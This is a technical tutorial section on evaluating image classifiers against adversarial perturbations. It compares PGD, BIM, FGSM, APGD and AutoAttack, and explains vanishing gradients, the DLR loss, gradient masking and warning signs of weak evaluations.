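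### Training under one norm and testing under the other

The same experiments show how little robustness carried over in either direction on MNIST. Each figure is the lowest accuracy after combining all the attacks for that norm:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 2.0 | Either norm, or L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
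| Against L2 attacks | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Against the worst of three attacks | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Geometry partly explains why the L2-trained network scores only 0.4%. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.3 can have an L2 norm of 8.4, more than four times the L2 training budget. Complete robustness at an L2 budget of 2 guarantees L-infinity robustness only up to 0.071. Measuring the network's accuracy across a range of L-infinity budgets would show how much protection it has between 0.071 and 0.3.

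On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh compared L-infinity with L1, the sum of the absolute changes. A network trained at 4/255 under L-infinity kept 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but only 16.4% under L1 attacks with a budget of 2000/255. A network trained on L1 attacks kept 66.2% under L1 and 53.4% under L-infinity, so robustness transferred much better from L1 to L-infinity than the other way. The gradient attacks were the strongest L1 attacks on both networks, which suggests that the staircase problem is mostly specific to MNIST.

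Some conflict between robustness under different norms may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is for a simple task with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label more often than not, and d weak features, each normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

An L-infinity perturbation of size 2η moves the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη, and an L1 perturbation of size 2 reverses the strong feature. Inputs labelled +1 therefore have the same distribution after the L-infinity attack as inputs labelled −1 have after the L1 attack. Any prediction that is correct for one group is wrong for the other, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%.

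Reversing the strong feature takes an L2 length of 2, so the argument also works for an L2 budget of 2. A classifier can still be robust to either attack alone. If η√d = 4, a classifier that adds up the weak features keeps 97.7% accuracy under that L2 budget but almost none under the L-infinity attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature isn't affected by the L-infinity attack but fails against the L2 one. Real images may not follow this model, and the proof doesn't show how large the trade-off is for them.

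### Robustness to several norms at once

Results under several norms combine image by image, just like results from several attacks under one norm. With the results that the comparison program stores, this takes one line:

```python
both = results[name, INF, 8/255, "PGD"] & results[name, 2, 0.5, "PGD"]
```

The mean of `both` is the accuracy against an adversary who may use either budget. Neither standard ball contains the other, so this number can be lower than the accuracy under either budget alone.

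Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on the worst of several attacks for each image. On CIFAR-10, this gave 61.1% accuracy against an adversary choosing between L-infinity and L1. Without a trade-off between the norms, accuracy could have reached at most 66.2%, the lower of the two accuracies achieved by networks specialised for one norm. The shortfall was much larger on MNIST, where accuracy against three norms was 52.4%, compared with 71.8% for the weakest specialised network. Training on PGD also led the jointly trained networks to learn the threshold units, which partly masked the gradients that PGD relies on.

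An adversary can also combine both norms on a single image, for example by using half of each norm's budget. Tramèr and Boneh prove that against a linear classifier this gains nothing over choosing one norm for each image. On their CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

This training takes more computation as the number of attacks grows. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes stochastic adversarial training to reduce that computation, based on the conjecture that training must cover every kind of perturbation, but not all at once.

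### One step against many under each norm

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared the three attacks directly by running Foolbox's versions under both norms. An attack scores 100 if, on every image, it finds a perturbation as small as the best attacks do.

| Foolbox attack | Wang, L-infinity | Wang, L2 | Undefended, L-infinity | Undefended, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or FGM | 60.3 | 35.9 | 56.2 | 45.5 |
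| BIM | 98.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| PGD | 94.6 | 86.4 | 95.4 | 93.6 |

The benchmark's Wang model matches RobustBench's L-infinity version in clean error, so the L2 column tests the network under a norm it wasn't trained for.

FGM scores below FGSM on all five CIFAR-10 models in the benchmark. The published scores are unreliable when an attack fails on some images, and both one-step attacks fail on about 8% of images here. But on another defended model, where both attacks succeed on every image, the gap is even wider, with FGSM at 62.1 and FGM at 25.6.

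Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Suppose an attack needs perturbations twice as large as the best ones on every image. Its score is about 89 if the best perturbations average a tenth of the budget at which the last image is misclassified, but about 57 if they average three tenths. The same inefficiency can therefore lead to different scores under two norms because the distances are spread differently.

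The search for the smallest successful budget may also make FGM look weaker under L2. The search starts at 1/255 under L-infinity and at 1 under L2. A single step can succeed at a small budget, overshoot at a larger one and succeed again at a still larger one. If FGM works at 0.5, fails at 1 and 2, and works at 4, the L2 search doubles the budget until it reaches 4, then searches between 2 and 4, so it never tries 0.5. The L-infinity search is less likely to miss a smaller successful budget because it starts at 1/255.

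Part of the cause may be in the attacks themselves. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it loses no effectiveness if their sizes change but their signs don't as the image is perturbed. FGM divides the budget among pixels according to those sizes, so the same change makes it less effective. But this can't be the full explanation, because both attacks achieve a share ρ of the best possible first-order gain if the gradient at the original image and the ideal direction are jointly normal with correlation ρ.

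L-infinity training could also make the loss more linear along the directions FGSM uses. The gap is 24 points on the Wang model and 11 on the undefended one, which fits that explanation, but two models are weak evidence. A single-step attack is weak under either norm, and there is reason to suspect it is weaker under L2.

### Why BIM beats PGD in Foolbox

BIM scores higher than PGD on all five models under both norms, which would be odd if the two differed only in PGD's random starting point. Their default step sizes in Foolbox also differ. BIM moves by 0.2ε per step, while PGD moves by 0.033ε under L-infinity and 0.025ε under L2.

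Cinà and colleagues kept these step sizes but gave each attack 99 steps at every budget. BIM could move a total of almost 20ε, while PGD could move 3.3ε under L-infinity and 2.5ε under L2. PGD's score is also lower relative to BIM's under L2, where PGD can move the least.

On a linear loss, a total step length of 2.5ε would be almost enough. Suppose PGD starts on the surface of the L2 ball, perpendicular to the gradient, as nearly all uniformly random starts do in high dimensions. After 99 steps of 0.025ε, it achieves about 98% of the largest possible gain. But it needs more than 50 of those steps to come within 30 degrees of the gradient's direction, while steps of 0.2ε would need only seven. On a real network, where the gradient keeps changing, the short steps leave PGD little time to follow it. The random start does some harm here, mainly because the steps are so short.

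Torchattacks' PGD also starts at random but takes longer steps of 2/255 under L-infinity (a quarter of the usual budget) and 0.2 under L2. On the Wang model it scored 97.8 and 94.9, within half a point of Foolbox's BIM under both norms. This suggests that the step size is responsible. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two libraries may differ in other ways, and Torchattacks draws its L2 starting points closer to the original image.

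Changing one setting at a time would settle the matter. With the functions from the comparison program, the test is short:

```python
for random in [False, True]:
    for fraction in [0.2, 0.025]:
        torch.manual_seed(0)
        accuracy, _ = robust_accuracy(model, x, y, 0.5, 2, steps=99,
                                      alpha=0.5 * fraction, random=random)
        print(random, fraction, accuracy)
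```

If step size is the cause, accuracy should be lower with a step of 0.2 than with 0.025, with or without a random start. If the random start is the cause, accuracy should be higher with it than without it at both step sizes. If the random start changes accuracy only at the smaller step size, that would mean the two settings interact, as the linear calculation suggests.

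## Why correctly implemented PGD can overstate robustness

PGD can miss adversarial examples even when the code has no bugs, which makes measured robust accuracy too high. This can happen because the step size is badly chosen, or because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes when a model is very confident. Some models also have gradients that lead an attack away from adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking.

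### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

```
L(x, y) = -z(y) + log(exp z(1) + ... + exp z(C))
```

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to a logit z(i) is the probability of that class, p(i). The chain rule then gives the input gradient:

```
∇ₓL = (p(y) - 1) ∇ₓz(y)  +  sum of p(i) ∇ₓz(i) over the wrong classes i
```

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, p(y) is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is tiny. This wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the gradient's signs or direction. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the whole gradient becomes exactly zero once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 100.

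Multiplying both logits of the earlier three-pixel model by 100 makes them 180 for A and 60 for B, without changing the model's prediction for any image. But p(B) is now about 10⁻⁵², which rounds to zero, so BIM never changes the image. The image therefore appears robust at every budget, although an L-infinity budget of 0.25 is enough to fool the model.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and attacked each version with 100 steps of L-infinity PGD at ε = 0.031. The division doesn't change the model's predictions, so all four versions have the same true robust accuracy. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made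 the measurement much more accurate. In their main results, an attack using cross-entropy left this model with 79.67% accuracy, while AutoAttack left it with 40.22%.

Anyone using the comparison program can repeat this test by passing `logits / 100` to the cross-entropy function in `score`. A small change in accuracy is normal, because dividing the logits also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class. A large drop means the gradients had been vanishing.

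Ordinary networks can have the same problem. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained undefended classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. When they attacked a ResNet-20 with PGD, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles they tried. They traced this to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic and in TF32, a less precise format that PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on Nvidia GPUs. A linear support vector machine trained on the same data had no zero gradients.

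### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss without exponentials, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

```
                 z(y) - (largest wrong logit)
DLR(x, y) = - ------------------------------------
               (highest logit) - (third-highest)
```

With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Adding 7 to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both differences by 100, so the loss is still −0.5 in either case. Neither operation changes the prediction. The addition doesn't change cross-entropy either, but the multiplication does.

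The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when it doesn't. It rises when the runner-up's logit gets closer to the correct class's, and also when the third-highest logit falls, so the attack concentrates on one competing class. Carlini and Wagner's loss uses only the numerator. It works about as well on average, but an extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle still mask its gradient.

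The comparison program computes its loss in one place, so a replacement for `score` is enough to switch every attack to DLR:

```python
def dlr_score(logits, y):
    top = logits.sort(dim=1, descending=True).values
    correct = logits.gather(1, y[:, None]).squeeze(1)
    wrong = logits.argmax(dim=1) != y
    rival = torch.where(wrong, top[:, 0], top[:, 1])
    loss = (rival - correct) / (top[:, 0] - top[:, 2] + 1e-12)
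    return loss, wrong

score = dlr_score
```

This loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify it for their two-class ballot models. The modified version is essentially Carlini and Wagner's loss.

Croce and Hein target a particular wrong class t by replacing the largest wrong logit with z(t) and the third-highest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Without the averaging, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever t was the third-highest class and the model was right, because the numerator and denominator would be equal.

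DLR can also fail, because it saturates when its denominator becomes extremely small. This happened when Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that rejects suspicious images and tends to give them nearly equal scores for every class. The attack left accuracy at 20% with DLR but 2% with cross-entropy.

### Adapting the step size

PGD's progress soon levels off when the step size is fixed. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except at the smallest step sizes, and those gave no better final results.

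In the earlier one-pixel example, BIM with α = 0.3 misses the misclassified region because it alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, on either side of it. Extra steps only repeat the cycle, but halving the step size to 0.15 takes the attack from either point to 0.45, where the model is wrong.

Auto-PGD (APGD) makes such reductions automatically. Apart from the first step, which has no momentum, it works as follows under L-infinity:

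```
α = 2ε
at every step:
    z    = Π(xₜ + α sign(g))
    xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75 (z - xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ - xₜ₋₁))
    store xₜ₊₁ if its loss is the highest so far
at a checkpoint, if progress has been poor:
    α = α/2
    continue from the stored point
```

Under L2, the update uses the normalised gradient instead of its sign. The last term in the second update is momentum, which carries over part of the previous move.

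A 100-step APGD run has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it did not change at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After halving, APGD returns to the best point found so far, because shorter steps search a smaller area, which should surround the best candidate.

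APGD's first steps are long enough to cross the whole ball, so it explores before it refines. Its checkpoints scale with the length of the run. With 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint comes after step 220, so the attack explores for longer than in a shorter run. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. The user only has to choose the number of steps.

### How much each change gained

Croce and Hein compared the losses and step rules on 43 defences trained for L-infinity robustness. Each attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The fixed-step column shows PGD with momentum and α = ε/4, the version that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

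| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | APGD | Gain from APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 0.84 points |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% | 0.96 points |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 1.94 points |

Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy by 4.37 points with fixed steps and 5.47 points with APGD. Changing the loss mattered more than changing the step rule, so an evaluator who can change only one of them in an existing PGD program should change the loss.

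These averages include both models where the choice of loss hardly matters and models where cross-entropy fails almost completely. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, APGD leaves 44.75% accuracy with cross-entropy and 44.28% with the targeted DLR loss. Under L2, the three losses gave nearly the same results.

With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models. Where it did worse, the best fixed step was usually 2ε, which is so long that the attack resembles a random search. Croce and Hein take this as a sign that those models mask their gradients.

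### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when following them is a poor way to find nearby adversarial examples. If the earlier two-pixel model, with the score 3x₁ − 4x₂, first rounded each pixel to the nearest 0.1, its gradient would be zero almost everywhere because rounding is flat between jumps. BIM would never change the image, and PGD would stay at its random starting point. But the model would still misclassify the image (0.5, 0.4), which FGSM found at ε = 0.1, because rounding doesn't change it.

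One remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack rounds the image as usual when it computes the prediction, but passes the gradient back through the rounding step unchanged. In the example, this restores the direction (−3, 4) and the attack succeeds in one step. Pintor and colleagues used BPDA on a defence that compresses images as JPEGs. Attacks computed on the undefended network had left 74% accuracy, and using BPDA with a better attack objective reduced this to 1%.

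Averaging noisy gradients makes them more reliable, as it does for randomised models, where the technique is called expectation over transformation (EoT). Pintor and colleagues applied EoT to a network whose activation function makes the loss extremely jagged. Combined with more steps and keeping the best iterate, it lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%. APGD without averaging left accuracy at 35% with the cross-entropy loss and 28% with the DLR loss.

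A network can also mask its gradients without any component that blocks them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports strong masking in fully differentiable models in 2024. Even the random seed can matter, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, discovered. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. They trained two CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings but different seeds:

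| Accuracy under | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between the networks by PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack. With these settings, seven of ten runs were unstable. Doubling the weight on the robustness penalty reduced the number to zero out of ten.

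### What AutoAttack combines

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that tend to fail on different models:

- APGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, also with nine target classes and 100 steps each.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

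An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. Targeting one class at a time helps because an untargeted attack may push the image toward the wrong class when another would be easier to reach. On one CIFAR-10 model, five untargeted runs of APGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 48.41%, while nine targeted runs reduced it to 35.93%.

The value of combining different attacks is clearest on models where some of them fail:

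| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jagged activation function | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Modified training loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

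AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and the gap exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the model's developers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four components. The accuracy it gave was never more than 12 points above that of the strongest component, while the cross-entropy attack was once 89 points above.

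### Warning signs

Carlini and colleagues list several patterns that should make an evaluator suspicious, but warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

FGSM should not beat a many-step attack. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse than FGSM, its later gradients are misleading or its settings are wrong. Plotting the loss at each step helps distinguish these causes. If the loss often falls, a smaller step may fix the problem.

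Accuracy should fall to chance at very large budgets, since an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image grey. With no limit, the attacker can swap in an image of another class, so if the model still classifies any image correctly, the attack stalled before finding an adversarial example. Mahmood and colleagues saw this with their ballot models, some of which appeared robust to perturbations of any size.

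Pintor and colleagues ran that test on six published defences. Against each one, APGD with an unlimited perturbation budget failed on at least two of ten images. They call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong as a judgement on the reported accuracy at 8/255, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search well close to it. For example, one of the six defences, a network by Carmon and colleagues, has 59% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy on 100 images, which is close to its 59.53% under AutoAttack on the full test set.

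Attacks that don't use the model's gradients should not beat those that do, because a white-box attacker can also run gradient-free attacks and attacks transferred from another model. If the weaker attacker does better, the gradients are failing to lead the white-box attack to adversarial examples that exist, as in the dispute over L2 robustness on MNIST. Li and colleagues flag a network when its accuracy is at least 8 percentage points lower under Square Attack, which is gradient-free, than under 10-step PGD. The attacks should also be compared image by image, because average accuracy can be similar even when the gradient-free attack breaks many images that PGD doesn't.

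*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of object detectors, makes the reverse argument. It takes the fact that its white-box attacks did great damage while its transferred attacks did almost nothing as evidence against masking. But transferred attacks can also fail because the source model is too different from the target, so Carlini and colleagues recommend using a source model as similar to the target as possible.

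More steps should not weaken an attack. With a fixed step size, the same start and no randomness, a longer run visits every point the shorter one visited, so it can only do worse if the code discards its best point. If accuracy is still falling when the number of steps doubles, the attack hasn't converged. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks at 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one intensity level, though some have needed a million. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a defence whose developers had reported 48% accuracy using ten steps, and found that accuracy fell to 0% with 100 steps.

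Li and colleagues measure convergence directly, using how much more the linear approximation could still gain within the budget. Ignoring the pixel range, under L-infinity this is

```
ε‖g‖₁ - g·(xₜ - x)        with g computed at xₜ
```

A value near zero normally means that the attack has reached a peak. The value is also zero when the gradient g has vanished, so the evaluator has to check the size of g as well.

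Pintor and colleagues turned signs like these into six automatic checks:

| Problem | How the check detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or causes an error | BPDA, or attack the logits |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more on average within an L2 distance of 0.001 | EoT |
| Discarded success | The last iterate fails but an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best iterate |
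| Unfinished search | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger α |
| Failed transfer | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Change the loss |

Passing such tests is weak evidence of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that accuracy falls steadily with more steps and larger budgets, as it should, but it also gives AutoAttack results, which are necessary. On Li and colleagues' unstable network, replacing 10-step PGD with APGD lowers accuracy from 28.7% to 19.2%, which looks normal for a stronger attack, and only Square Attack, another part of AutoAttack, reveals the problem.

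A smooth attack also does not measure how robust the model is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves even when their robust accuracy was very different.

### What recent work asks of an evaluation

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and recent papers mostly treat it that way. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computation by leaving out FAB, taking 40 steps instead of 100 and testing a quarter of the images. Its results are about half a point above the leaderboard's. That is acceptable for comparing models within the paper, but dropping FAB is riskier for an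 unfamiliar defence, since FAB was the strongest of the four attacks on five of the CIFAR-10 models Croce and Hein tested.

AutoAttack alone is not enough for a defence that works in a new way. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a network that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It combines predictions from different layers using an operation called CrossMax, which normalises their scores and keeps one of the highest for each class. The table gives accuracy on 100 images at 8/255. AutoAttack and 500-step PGD are separate attacks, and each row below PGD adds a change to the attack above it:

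| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack here, probably because its extra steps helped it cope with the noise. Removing CrossMax produced the largest gain of any single change on CIFAR-10. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around a particular defence, so trying it requires understanding that defence.

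An existing test would have shown that the original evaluation's attack was too weak to support any claim about the defence. The test retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

Adaptive attacks also need checking. Zhang and colleagues' first version ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous one's output instead of from the original image, so the final perturbations were up to ten times too large. They now save the adversarial images and score them with a separate script, which also checks the original defence.

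Other recent work suggests that many evaluations still fall short of this standard. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that many evaluations lack rigour and that robustness to small bounded perturbations remains largely unsolved. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes reliable evaluation as contested and evolving, citing inflated results for defences that clean images with a diffusion model. Cinà and colleagues recommend auditing the attack library too, because the same attack can be far weaker in one library than in another.

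A reasonable minimum for a new defence is therefore AutoAttack from a verified implementation, the warning-sign tests, and a serious adaptive attack. If a network differs from earlier ones only in ordinary adversarial training, AutoAttack is usually enough.

### What plain PGD is still good for

A quick PGD run can reject a bad defence before anyone runs AutoAttack, because the adversarial examples it finds are valid even if the attack is weak. On models without masking, PGD can still be slightly weaker than AutoAttack, although *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) calls them equivalent. In Croce and Hein's tests, even APGD with cross-entropy left 57.00% accuracy on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, while AutoAttack left 53.42%.

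PGD is also easy to modify, which makes it a good base for adaptive attacks like Zhang and colleagues', and it takes little enough compute to run throughout training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks the validation images with PGD after every epoch, stops training when robustness gets worse, and uses APGD and AutoAttack only on the finished models. Choosing a network this way is risky, as Li and colleagues' unstable runs show, because masking can raise its PGD accuracy while its true robustness falls. Running Square Attack on a sample of validation images before accepting a network would catch cases like theirs.
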